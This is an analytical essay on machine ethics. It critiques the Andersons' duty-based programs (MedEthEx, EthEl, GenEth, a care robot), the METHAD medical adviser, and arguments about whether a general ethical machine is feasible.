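In 2006, Anderson and colleagues said they planned to test whether the rule worked in other dilemmas involving the same three duties. EthEl, their medication reminder, is the main evidence that it does. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes the rule running on Nao, a small humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can find the patient, walk over, bring the medicine, talk and e-mail the overseer. The Andersons believed it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do.

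EthEl goes beyond MedEthEx because it acts, whereas MedEthEx gives advice that a doctor may ignore. EthEl also has to choose when to act, because the stakes change while it waits.

The overseer, usually a doctor, supplies five facts: when the medicine is due, the most harm that could come from missing it, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the medicine could do, and how long it would take to lose that good. As time passes, reminding scores higher on nonmaleficence and beneficence, and not reminding scores lower. The robot reminds the patient when the rule makes reminding preferable. If the patient ignores or refuses the reminder, the robot compares notifying the overseer with not notifying in the same way.

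The rule determines when the robot reminds a patient to take a pill. Suppose missing the pill would lead to severe harm after four hours, the harm scores change at a steady rate, and the difference in autonomy is −2, as it is for a refusal that is not fully autonomous. The difference on nonmaleficence then grows by one point an hour. The harm clause requires one point, so the robot reminds the patient an hour after the pill was due. If the worst outcome after four hours is only some harm, the reminder comes after two hours. If the pill prevents no harm but offers a significant benefit that disappears over four hours, the large-benefit clause requires three points, so the reminder comes after three hours. If the pill offers only some benefit, the difference never reaches three points and the robot gives no reminder.

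The timing is broadly sensible, since the robot interrupts sooner when more is at stake, but it depends heavily on the autonomy score. Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, describe EthEl as starting with scores of (0, 0, −1) for reminding and (0, 0, 2) for not reminding. After some hours, the scores for reminding reach (2, 2, −1), and the robot reminds the patient. But if the autonomy score for not reminding stays at +2, reminding scores 3 lower on that duty, and no clause in the published rule allows a difference of −3. The robot would stay silent however much harm was coming, just as MedEthEx recommends that a doctor accept the infection patient's refusal.

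Lucas and Comstock avoid this result by having the robot add up each option's three scores and pick the option with the higher total. The Andersons can't have learned that rule, because it would overrule the infection patient, whose differences in favour of accepting (−4, −4 and 3) add up to −5. For EthEl to remind anyone under the published clauses, not reminding must score no more than +1 on autonomy, which means the robot must treat the patient's failure to take the pill as less than a fully autonomous decision.

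This is reasonable for a patient who has forgotten, and a reminder may even help the patient do what they want, but it isn't reasonable for a patient who has thought about it and refused. The version of the rule in *Robot Be Good* omits the condition about full autonomy. Under that version, the robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Anderson and Anderson may have been simplifying for a magazine. But none of the five facts that the overseer enters concerns the patient's reasons, and the patient is assumed to be a competent adult. The robot therefore receives no information about whether the patient has freely and knowingly refused, which is the decisive consideration in MedEthEx.

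### How close the two dilemmas are

EthEl could reuse the rule because the Andersons matched the parts of the new dilemma to the parts of the old one. The three duties stayed the same, and each decision still had two options. Taking the medicine, like accepting the treatment, is always the better choice for the patient's health. Anderson and Anderson write that notifying the overseer corresponds to trying again.

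That correspondence is the most doubtful step. A doctor who tries again is still talking to the patient, who can refuse a second time, whereas a robot that e-mails the overseer bypasses the patient. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, explain that trying again is a minimal violation of autonomy, and that they excluded the maximum violation from the original dilemma because nobody would force treatment on the patient. Notifying the overseer isn't forced treatment either, but it is plausibly worse than another conversation. For a later care robot with more duties, the Andersons themselves scored warning a patient −1 on autonomy and notifying the overseer −2.

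Under the original rule, that one point would have prevented EthEl from ever alerting anyone, even if the patient might die. If notifying scores −2 and not notifying scores +1, the difference on autonomy is −3, which no clause permits. So the rule carries over to medicine reminders if people score a report to the overseer and a second attempt at persuasion as equally intrusive, not merely because the same three duties are involved.

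EthEl shows that a rule learned for an adviser can control a robot and can handle stakes that rise over time. It is much weaker evidence of moral transfer. *Robot Be Good* describes a robot acting on the rule but does not compare the robot's choices with the verdicts of ethicists who have considered reminders and notifications in their own right. MedEthEx at least had that kind of test for refused treatments. The Andersons, not the program, also noticed that the two dilemmas were alike and decided which option in one corresponded to which in the other.

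The Andersons wrote that a full version of EthEl would need a more complicated ethical principle than the existing rule, though they expected the same general approach to produce it. They imagined this version spending a day in a home for the elderly. It leaves its charger when its batteries are full, offers to fetch drinks and carry messages, breaks off to find a nurse for a resident in distress, delivers medicine at ten o'clock and goes back to recharge while the residents watch television. These choices involve more than two options and a duty to keep the robot itself in working order.

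## The argument from one domain to all domains

The day imagined for EthEl in a home for the elderly would soon raise questions unrelated to medicine. Anderson and Anderson give the example of a care system that watches over a woman, which reduces her privacy somewhat, and promises to remind her when her favourite show is on. The rule in MedEthEx and EthEl covers neither privacy nor promises. Whether the Andersons' result gives any reason to expect a machine that could handle such a day, or life outside the home, depends partly on what people mean by "generalises".

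People who say the method generalizes might mean that the program handles new cases of the same dilemma, such as another patient refusing another drug. MedEthEx did this with 14 cases. They might mean that it handles new dilemmas in the same field, such as whether a doctor should tell a woman that her husband has an infection she could catch. EthEl is a small step towards this, and Anderson and colleagues also wanted to bring justice into the medical cases if bioethicists agreed about it. They might also mean that the method works in new fields, with a separate rule for each. Anderson and colleagues thought it reasonable to believe that law, business and journalism each involve balancing a set of duties specific to that field, and they planned to try their approach there. The most ambitious meaning is that a single machine can reach defensible verdicts in open-ended settings, as a general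 ethical machine would have to.

A rule for each field falls far short of one machine for everything, though a machine with enough rules can look general. Suppose a company doctor discovers that a lorry driver has epilepsy. The driver begs her to keep it quiet, the company pays her salary, and other people use the roads. Medical ethics, business ethics and the law all bear on the case. A machine with a rule for each would still have to work out which rule to apply, or how to combine them, and until it can, a person must. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) uses roughly this test to identify narrow AI. If the context changes even a little, somebody generally has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well again. By that standard, the Andersons reconfigured a narrow system once, from refused treatments to missed pills.

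### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

A general ethical machine is possible in principle if nothing in logic, physics or ethics rules it out, and feasible with known methods if people could build one by extending existing techniques. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson said she believed ethics was "in principle, computable". She could be right even if nobody ever computes most of it.

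Playing checkers perfectly by exploring every path through the game is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quotes an estimate by the programmer A. L. Samuel that this would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of moves, which would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries for a machine that examined three choices every nanosecond. But Samuel's own program looked only a few moves ahead, learned from its games how much weight to give various features of the board, and beat a human champion. The impracticality of exploring every path was therefore very little evidence about whether other methods could work.

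A working program shows only that the task it performs is possible and feasible. MedEthEx shows this for cases where a patient refuses treatment. Any wider claim needs a further argument.

### Four premises

The Andersons never set out a formal argument from MedEthEx to a general ethical machine. They did say in 2007 that its answers to the untrained cases gave preliminary support to a broader hypothesis, that principles learned from some cases by their method would enable a machine to find the acceptable action in others. An argument that goes all the way would need something like these premises:

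1. People can repeat the method in other domains and join the resulting rules in one machine.
2. Those domains contain agreed answers for the program to learn from.
3. A finite list of graded duties can describe any case.
4. A machine can find the duty scores for itself.

If all four are true, people can build a general ethical machine.

The Andersons gave some support to the first three premises. They described their learning system as general enough to work with any set of prima facie duties, as long as ethicists agree about the cases. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, they predicted that ethicists would probably reach a consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines. That is encouraging for a designer who can choose the area, but a general ethical machine must handle whatever area it is faced with. The Andersons were also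 ready to add duties or finer scales as needed to describe cases, but premise 3 requires that the additions eventually stop.

The Andersons deliberately set premise 4 aside. They focused on the ethical decision itself and called gathering the information for it a separate and considerable challenge.

The argument needs all of these premises. If people can't combine the rules, they will have useful advisory programs but none that can help the company doctor. If a domain has no agreed answers, the ethicist training the program has no uncontroversial answers to enter. The program could still learn the answers favoured by one school of thought, but its verdicts would be as disputed as that school's.

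If no finite list of duties is enough, some cases with identical scores will need different answers, and adding examples won't solve this. The cancer patient and the man who believes a rumour about his antibiotic may be two such cases. If a machine can't find the scores, people will still have to make many of the moral judgments.

Because the conclusion depends on all four premises, it is also less likely than any one of them. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, and that the premises are independent, should put the chance that all four are true at only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent.

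The demonstration is evidence only for premise 1, since the Andersons assumed the other three when they fixed the answers, duties and scores in advance. The experiment could still have counted against premise 3, because no set of clauses could have fitted the ethicists' answers if those answers had violated dominance. The answers passed that test, but it is lenient, because clauses of this kind can fit any set of answers that respects dominance.

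There is little evidence even for premise 1. It consists of one dilemma and a related one, which the Andersons matched to the first by hand.

### What the result refutes, and what a failure would not

Some critics found it obvious that ethics is not the sort of thing a machine can compute. If this means that no machine can learn and apply any explicit ethical principle, MedEthEx is a counterexample. The program turned ethicists' verdicts into an explicit rule, and EthEl then acted on it, which answers the possible objection that the ethicists did all the ethics and the program did only clerical work.

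In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson said the project's original purpose was to give evidence that machines need not be fully developed before their behaviour raises ethical concerns, that ethics is representable and computable, and that ethical principles can guide what autonomous systems do. A pill reminder that has to decide when to report a patient is good evidence for the first and third claims. The second is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how much of ethics is computable. The Andersons showed that a machine can compute some of it, which is enough to answer the critic, but a general ethical machine would have to compute much more.

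Suppose instead that one of the premises is false and no list of duties can describe every case. The Andersons' method would then never produce a general ethical machine, but some other method still might. Moor made a similar point in 2007 about the objection that there is no algorithm for ethics. Even if no algorithm tells anyone exactly what to do in every situation, he argued, people still somehow make good ethical decisions, and he saw no reason why a robot could not have a similar procedure. Computers often find acceptable answers where no known algorithm finds the best one, as Samuel's program did.

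Other researchers were already trying methods that relied on different assumptions. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible verdicts on new cases without using an explicit principle. Guarini nevertheless concluded that principles were also needed, partly because people use them to revise their moral beliefs. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed searching the web for people's opinions about actions and their consequences, which would replace the agreement of ethicists with something closer to a majority vote. These projects had their own weaknesses, but they would not necessarily fail if the Andersons' method did.

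The Andersons argue that machine ethics depends on making ethics computable where experts agree. This is plausible if it means computable by any method. The failure of duty scores and inductive logic programming would not be a good reason to give up on machine ethics, because another method might work.

### Scope is the easy part

The Andersons had already written a program, Jeremy, with no limits on its subject matter. It adds up likely pleasure and displeasure, and its input can be any action that anyone can describe.

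Suppose a man at a party wonders whether to read his sister's private diary aloud. She is very likely to be very displeased, which counts for −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Four guests are each somewhat likely to be somewhat pleased, which counts for 4 × (1 × 0.5) = 2. Reading the diary therefore scores +0.4. Leaving it shut affects nobody and scores 0, so Jeremy recommends reading it. With only three guests, reading it would score 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1, and Jeremy would recommend leaving it shut. Hardly anyone would think that the sister's claim to privacy depends on whether there are three guests or four.

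Nothing in the program is specific to diaries or parties, so it would work the same way for a war or a blocked gutter. It can also compare as many options as the user enters. Because each action gets a single total, the program can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, as the MedEthEx rule can. If two totals are equal, the theory counts both actions as correct. The program that the Andersons abandoned is therefore broader in scope and more consistent than the one that replaced it.

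Jeremy has this scope because the user does nearly all the work. He has to think of the options, notice everyone they affect and judge how those people will feel. If he forgets his sister, Jeremy will score the reading at +2 and recommend it with no sign that anything is missing. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine can follow the utilitarian theory at least as well as a person can, provided it has the same data a person would need.

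Unlimited scope is no great achievement by itself, because a general ethical machine also has to give defensible answers and work out what is at stake without help. Jeremy accepts any case, and MedEthEx gives defensible answers in 18 cases, but people supply the inputs to both. A convinced hedonistic utilitarian will reply that Jeremy's answer about the diary is right, or that it only looks wrong because the user left out the sister's later misery and the guests' loss of trust in their host. On that view, Jeremy already has the correct theory and lacks only a way to find its inputs. But most ethicists reject the theory, and even its supporters should want the machine to identify the effects on the sister without being told.

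### The first-step fallacy

Anderson and colleagues called ethical advisers "a good first step" toward machines that follow ethical principles themselves. People in AI have used the phrase for decades. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, was suspicious of it because calling something a first step assumes that a successful last step exists. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had pointed out in the 1960s that optimism about AI rested on what he called the first-step fallacy. Someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. Similarly, limited early success is no basis for predicting that a project will eventually succeed, since a serious problem that nobody has noticed may lie ahead.

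The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) revived the point in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The first of the four common fallacies about AI she described is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward something much broader. She also repeated an analogy from Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

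Dreyfus and Mitchell both thought people kept overlooking one obstacle, the need for common sense. Mitchell describes how its absence undermined the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules written by human specialists. The specialists relied on everyday knowledge without realising it, so they never put it into the rules, and the programs often failed in unfamiliar situations. MedEthEx is also an expert system, but it avoids this problem because a health worker, who has common sense, answers its questions.

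By 1955, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus recount, the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had concluded that strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world. The Andersons' scores support this conclusion, since −2 can stand for a preventable death. But a machine that can store that score may still be unable to recognise a situation that is leading to such a death.

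The roboticist Alan Winfield made a similar point from within machine ethics in *How ethical is your ethical robot*. He wrote that Moor's scale of ethical agents is not linear. The step from ethical impact agents to implicit ones is fairly small, the step from implicit to explicit agents is much bigger, and the gulf between explicit and full agents is huge. He saw a gulf there because a full agent would almost certainly require something close to human intelligence. A general ethical machine need not be a full ethical agent, but operating in open-ended settings may well require that level of intelligence too.

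The objection is logically sound, because one success does not show that an approach will eventually reach its goal. But Dreyfus also held that there was no reason to think AI was making progress, or even that it was possible, and that does not follow. Early failure, like early success, is a poor guide to how a project will end. When Dreyfus argued in the 1970s from the failures of early AI, Moor replied that anyone could bring the same complaint against any science in its early stages.

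Some systems described as first steps do lead to more general ones, as GPT-3, which is on Mitchell's list, did. The language models that followed it write software, draft contracts and discuss moral problems from almost any part of life. Deep Blue, by contrast, never did anything but play chess. In 2023, *Generative AI vs. AGI* observed that until very recently every AI system in practical use had been clearly narrow.

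GPT-3 and MedEthEx differ in the kind of work that remained. GPT-3 could take in text on any subject from the start, and its developers made a lot of progress by building larger models of the same kind and training them further. Extending MedEthEx in the same way would mean adding rules for more dilemmas. That might eventually establish premise 1, but it would not make ethicists agree, complete the list of duties or teach a machine to interpret a situation. The first-step objection is now much weaker against language models, but it still applies to the Andersons' program.

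### Testing competence one area at a time

Moor offered a way to measure progress without guessing where it will end. In 1979 he argued that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision is an empirical question, to be judged by its record of decisions and the justifications it gives for them. How much each matters depends on the kind of decision. If someone keeps picking winning horses, nobody needs to hear the reasons. A professor's grades are harder to classify as correct or incorrect, so checking them requires looking at the professor's reasons for each one.

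His examples from medicine and chemistry anticipate the Andersons' work. MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules, advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections and could explain how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. DENDRAL could work out the structure of molecules in certain families as well as the best human experts, but in most of chemistry it performed like a novice or worse. Tests on those families alone would not have shown how badly it did elsewhere.

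Moor applied the same approach to ethics in 2007. Ethical standards are somewhat fuzzy, so he thought a robot's justifications would be the most convincing evidence of its competence. If they were at least as persuasive as those of good human decision makers, observers could establish the robot's competence inductively "for a given area of ethical decision making". The robot might do well in some situations and badly in others. Moor thought robots were very unlikely to be competent over a wide range of situations in the near future. He made this forecast long before today's language models.

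The Andersons planned a test of this sort. The philosopher Colin Allen and two colleagues had proposed one in which an evaluator compares descriptions of what a person and a machine did in the same dilemma. The machine passes if the evaluator does not judge it the less moral of the two significantly more often than the person. The Andersons thought this standard was too low, given how people behave. They wanted to compare the machine's decisions, and the principles behind them, with those of a trained ethicist.

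Moor distinguished between whether a machine can make a decision well and whether it should be allowed to make it. A machine might be able to choose a woman's dinner well, but she could still reasonably insist on choosing it herself. But after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, there might be a good case for giving the job of distributing aid to a machine that did it more fairly than the officials in charge. Moor set one firm limit in 1979, that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are or which take priority.

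It is hard to see how a general ethical machine could stay within that limit. The ethicists set MedEthEx's priorities through their verdicts, but a machine in open-ended settings would face conflicts between values that nobody had ranked. To resolve such a conflict, it would have to give some value priority, at least in that case. Deborah Johnson raised a related difficulty in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, arguing that Moor's restriction is not possible because values are intertwined with computer decision making.

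Moor's test works best when the test cases resemble the cases the machine will handle in use. Suppose a machine makes no mistakes in 300 cases picked at random from those. A machine with a 1 per cent error rate would do this only about one time in 20, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is roughly 0.05. People could therefore be fairly confident that the true error rate is below 1 per cent. The calculation does not apply if somebody picked the 300 cases because they were easy to score.

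MedEthEx is an extreme example because its 18 cases are all the possible cases of a single dilemma and include no sample of anything outside it. Adding more areas would help, but researchers naturally begin, as the Andersons did, where ethicists agree and the facts are easy to obtain. Even many successes in such areas would be weak evidence about areas that researchers had avoided because ethicists disagreed or the facts were hard to obtain.

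## Repeating the method domain by domain

The first premise of the argument for a general ethical machine is that people can repeat the Andersons' method in other domains and combine the resulting rules in one machine. The Andersons made much more progress on repeating the method than on combining the rules. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that helps ethicists work out a separate decision principle for each type of dilemma, in any domain they choose. A journal version appeared in 2018.

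The Andersons chose MedEthEx's three duties and fixed scale in advance, but GenEth starts with neither. An ethicist names a dilemma and two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist says which action is better, lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, and scores how strongly each feature is present or absent in each action. The program turns each feature into a duty to maximise it if it is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, and a duty to minimise it if the reverse is true.

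The list of duties and the scales grow when cases contradict each other. The Andersons' cancer patient and the man who believes a rumour about his antibiotic have the same scores, so GenEth detects a contradiction if an ethicist would press the first to reconsider but leave the second alone. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to name a feature present in only one of the cases, or widen a scale so that an earlier death counts for more than mild complications. This deals with a weakness of MedEthEx, provided someone thinks to enter both cases.

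### Learning from two drivers

Anderson and Anderson's worked example is a car with automated controls. The driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car must either take control or leave the driver alone.

In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear. The ethicist lists three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) on these features, in that order, and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). Leaving the driver alone is right, so the positive example is (0, 0, 2) and the negative example is (0, 0, −2).

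The scores run from −1 to 1, so the differences run from −2 to 2. The program begins with one clause whose minimums are (−2, −2, −2), which covers both examples. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 excludes the negative example and keeps the positive one. At this stage, an action is preferable if it is no more than one point worse on autonomy.

The second driver keeps wandering in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The car should take control, so the positive example is (0, 2, −2) and the negative example is (0, −2, 2). Under the rule from the first case, the car would wrongly leave the driver alone.

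The program therefore returns to (−2, −2, −2) with two negative examples to exclude. It excludes both by raising the minimums for staying in lane and for autonomy to −1. The resulting clause, (−2, −1, −1), covers the first driver but not the second, whose difference on autonomy is −2, so the program adds another clause. Only the score for staying in lane can be used to cover (0, 2, −2) and exclude (0, 0, −2), so the program raises that minimum to 1, which gives (−2, 1, −2).

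An action is now preferable if it is at least one point better on staying in lane, or if it is no more than one point worse on both staying in lane and autonomy.

The third driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not interfere. This case adds two features, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. It also reveals a problem with how the program infers duties. The worse action keeps within the limit and the better one does not, so the procedure, taken literally, gives a duty to minimise keeping within the limit. Anderson and Anderson report a duty to maximise it, which is sensible, but presumably the ethicist had to supply it.

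In the remaining three cases, one driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, one greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason, and one fails to brake for a person in the road. The car should take control each time.

### Testing the driving rule

The published rule has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least one point better on staying in lane.
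- It is at least one point better on preventing a collision.
- It is at least one point better on preventing imminent harm.
- It is at least one point better on keeping within the speed limit, and no more than one point worse on preventing imminent harm.
- It is no more than one point worse on staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing imminent harm.

In the case of the person in the road, the driver can't change lanes. In a variant where it is too late to brake but the next lane is clear, the car could save the pedestrian by taking control and swerving. Anderson and Anderson scored preventing the harm +1 and allowing it −1. If leaving the lane scores −1 and staying in it scores +1, swerving is two points better on imminent harm, while carrying on is two points better on staying in lane. Either difference is enough to make an action preferable, so each action is ethically preferable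 to the other.

The charitable reading is that the two actions are tied. But Anderson and Anderson wrote in 2015 that a system can choose any action tied for first place, so a car following this rule could stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian it had room to avoid.

The clause about speed includes a condition about harm because the case of the driver on the way to hospital required one. The clause about lanes has no such condition because no training case involved a conflict between staying in lane and preventing harm. The five duties form ten pairs that can conflict, but the six training cases cover only five of those pairs, four of which involve the driver's autonomy. If an ethicist entered the swerving car as a seventh case, the program could add the missing condition. The rule would still give protecting a bumper and protecting a pedestrian equal priority until someone entered an eighth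 case.

Conflicts of this kind are common. The published scales allow 9,113 different comparisons between two actions, and the rule makes each action preferable to the other in 6,498 of them, or about 71 per cent. The figure for MedEthEx was about one in five. Many of these comparisons would never arise on a road, so a real car would not face a conflict 71 per cent of the time. But a one-point advantage on any of three duties is enough to satisfy the driving rule, and with five duties each action will often have an advantage on at least one of them.

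Anderson and Anderson say that the rule comes from relatively few cases and does not cover every behaviour people might expect of an assisted driving system, or all the ways those behaviours interact. They expect more cases to refine it, but as with MedEthEx, somebody has to think of those cases.

### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons had planned to compare their machines' decisions with those of trained ethicists, and they did so with GenEth. They named their test after Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence without first defining intelligence. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions across four domains: reminding patients to take medicine, reconsidering refused treatments, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers (about 88 per cent) matched the program's.

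One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The four outside ethicists agreed with it on 25, 25, 24 and 21 of the 28 questions, or 95 of 112 in total (85 per cent). A majority of the five agreed with the program on every question. They disagreed most about refused treatments, the dilemma that MedEthEx had handled.

About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases. GenEth fits its rules to all the training cases, so agreement on these questions shows that other ethicists shared the verdicts the program had received, but not that the program could extend them to new cases.

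The other 11 questions are a better test of learning, but at least some closely resembled the training cases. The two new driving questions involved a driver slightly over the speed limit and a bale of hay with no mention of a vehicle behind. The overall percentage also doesn't show how often the outside ethicists agreed with the program on the new questions. That rate could be anywhere from 61 per cent (27 of 44 answers), if all 17 disagreements were about the new questions, to 100 per cent, if none were.

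Anderson and Anderson believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. This might clear up misunderstandings, but it would also encourage the ethicists to see each case as a list of the features the program uses. Outside a test, nobody words the situation so that its important features stand out.

Despite these reservations, the method worked on four types of dilemma, and ethicists outside the project mostly accepted the answers. That is much better evidence of repeatability than the Andersons had in 2007.

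### A robot with one rule for all its actions

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that chooses among six actions instead of two. It can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medicine, engage a patient who has been still for too long, warn a patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or look for something to do. The project's ethicist used GenEth to develop seven duties that apply to all six actions. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions of the system in a simulated robot and a real one.

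The robot first reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether its battery is low, whether it is time for a reminder and whether the patient has refused the medicine. A decision tree, learned from examples the ethicist provided, converts these facts into a score for each action on each duty. The robot then ranks the actions by its learned principle and carries out the highest.

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the scores for one such moment. The table leaves out three duties on which every action scores 0: preventing harm, avoiding a lack of interaction, and preventing prolonged immobility.

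| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good to the patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Charging is at least as good as engaging, warning and notifying on every duty and better on at least one, so dominance eliminates those three. The robot has to choose among charging, reminding and seeking a task, each of which is best on a different duty. It reminds the patient, so under the principle, keeping a commitment outweighs the robot's own readiness and the good it might do elsewhere.

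This goes well beyond MedEthEx, which relied on a health worker's answers for its scores. The robot works out its own scores, so within its limited domain it does what premise 4 requires. But ten yes-or-no facts can describe at most 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 situations, and some of those are impossible, since a battery can't be both low and fully charged. The robot can't distinguish a crying patient from a sleeping one unless at least one of the ten facts differs.

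The seven duties also don't cover one of the Andersons' own examples. In Scientific American, they imagined two residents who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to one and explains that this is fair because the other watched a favourite show the day before. To do this, it would need a duty of fairness and a record of the previous day's viewing, and neither is on the care robot's lists.

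The rule must also be transitive for sorting the actions to give a reliable winner, and GenEth's way of learning does not guarantee that. In the driving example, the car might have a third option of braking in its lane, which scores 0 on imminent harm because it neither prevents all the harm nor allows the worst of it. If carrying on scores −2 and swerving +2, then braking beats carrying on, but swerving ties with both. A program that compares neighbours in a list and leaves ties in place could start with carrying on, swerving and braking in that order and never move carrying on from the top. The care robot's principle may well be free of such problems, but its designers would have to check.

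The Andersons wanted explicit principles so that a machine could justify its actions. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could not yet explain its choices, because much of its knowledge was implicit in the decision tree, the clauses and the cases behind them. They propose a formal system of arguments and counterarguments to make this knowledge explicit.

### A medical adviser built another way

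A team at the Technical University of Munich returned to medical ethics with a different kind of program. IEAI's *METHAD* describes the original plan to build a prototype explicit ethical agent that would advise doctors, and to try several forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Meier, Hein and colleagues' *METHAD* presents a version that uses a fuzzy cognitive map instead.

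A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of nodes joined by weighted causal connections. Some of METHAD's nodes stand for facts about a case, such as whether the patient is an adult or has the capacity to decide. Others stand for Beauchamp and Childress's principles. At each step, a node multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of their connection and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then converts the total into the node's new value, between 0 and 1. The process repeats until the values settle, and a final node gives the recommendation, from 0 for strong opposition to a treatment to 1 for strong support.

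A genetic algorithm sets the weights. It starts with a pool of random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations come closest to ethicists' verdicts on the cases, combines them into a new generation and occasionally adds random changes. The team took the cases from published collections, partly to reduce the influence of any one region or country.

METHAD covers more kinds of case than MedEthEx. In one, parents want to stop chemotherapy for a ten-year-old with leukaemia because of the side effects, although the child's chances are very good, and METHAD recommends continuing. In another, a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment. METHAD's support for treatment rises sharply at first because the benefit is so large, then falls once the patient's capacity to decide takes effect, and it finally recommends respecting the refusal. This matches the Andersons' verdict on the infection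 patient, for whom no simple weighted sum could fit their scores. METHAD also uses weights, but its S-shaped functions and repeated steps can represent relationships that a simple sum cannot.

Meier and colleagues had 69 cases, and they repeatedly trained METHAD on some of them and tested it on the rest. It agreed with the ethicists in 92 per cent of training cases and 75 per cent of test cases, so part of its success in training seems to have come from fitting those particular cases. If 75 per cent means about 52 of the 69, the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 84 per cent. The team say that they would need hundreds more cases to make the recommendations robust, and that they only wanted to find out whether the approach could work in principle.

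It did work to that extent, which makes the Andersons' success look less like a peculiarity of one algorithm. But METHAD only adds another method in the same domain. Its users still answer a fixed set of questions about each patient, and its weights don't give doctors a rule they could remember and dispute, as MedEthEx does.

### Joining the rules

Anderson and Anderson developed GenEth's four rules for four separate types of dilemma. A machine with all four rules would have to identify which one applied, whereas in GenEth a person enters the type of dilemma. Anderson and Anderson mention a program by Bruce McLaren that does part of this task for professional engineering. It uses information about a new dilemma to predict which stored principles and past cases are relevant, but doesn't judge what anyone should do. Because it covers only engineering, it would not help a machine identify that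 an engineering problem was also a medical one.

Sometimes two rules apply at once. Suppose a driver has chest pains, understands that he may be having a heart attack, and refuses on religious grounds to go to hospital. Then his car starts to drift out of its lane. His refusal stands under the MedEthEx rule however much harm he risks, but under the driving rule one point for staying in lane is enough to take control away from him. The car might sensibly take control, pull over and ask him again, but neither rule was learned with that option among the choices.

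The two rules give the man's autonomy very different importance, and rightly so, because refusing treatment endangers him while driving badly endangers other people. Anyone combining the rules would want to use that reason, but neither rule distinguishes harm to the man from harm to others. The people who set up each dilemma could take that distinction for granted.

One way to combine rules is to let one of them always prevail. In a section of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen describes an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient patient take over the steering but locks the patient out if a collision is imminent, so safety always takes priority over independence. This is sensible for a wheelchair, but the Andersons reject fixed rankings of duties in general because they agree with Ross that any duty can be overridden.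 Their example in the same paper is a robot that rightly pushes a child over, causing some harm, to stop him running in front of a speeding car.

Another way is to merge the rules into one, as the care robot does for its six actions. The designers then need a common scale, so that −2 for a broken promise means as much as −2 for a missed treatment. They also need more cases. If two rules have five duties each and share none, each rule has ten possible conflicts between pairs of duties. Merging them adds 25 more, between duties from different domains. Specialists in either field may never have considered these conflicts, so designers can't rely on existing verdicts.

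A machine could also hand the problem to a person whenever two rules conflict. That suits an adviser such as MedEthEx, but not a car that has a second or two to act. It also abandons the aim of combining the rules in the cases where that is difficult.

### Whether anyone needs a general machine

The joining problem matters only if some machines have to work across domains. In the 2021 interview, Anderson and colleagues discussed whether a finite set of principles could cover every situation a machine might face. Susan Anderson replied that, for the foreseeable future, people would probably build autonomous machines for particular domains, each with a limited number of relevant features and duties. A rule learned for a machine's domain would then be enough. She also held that there are always better and worse things a machine can do when it interacts with people, so the rule should govern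 all its actions, even trivial ones.

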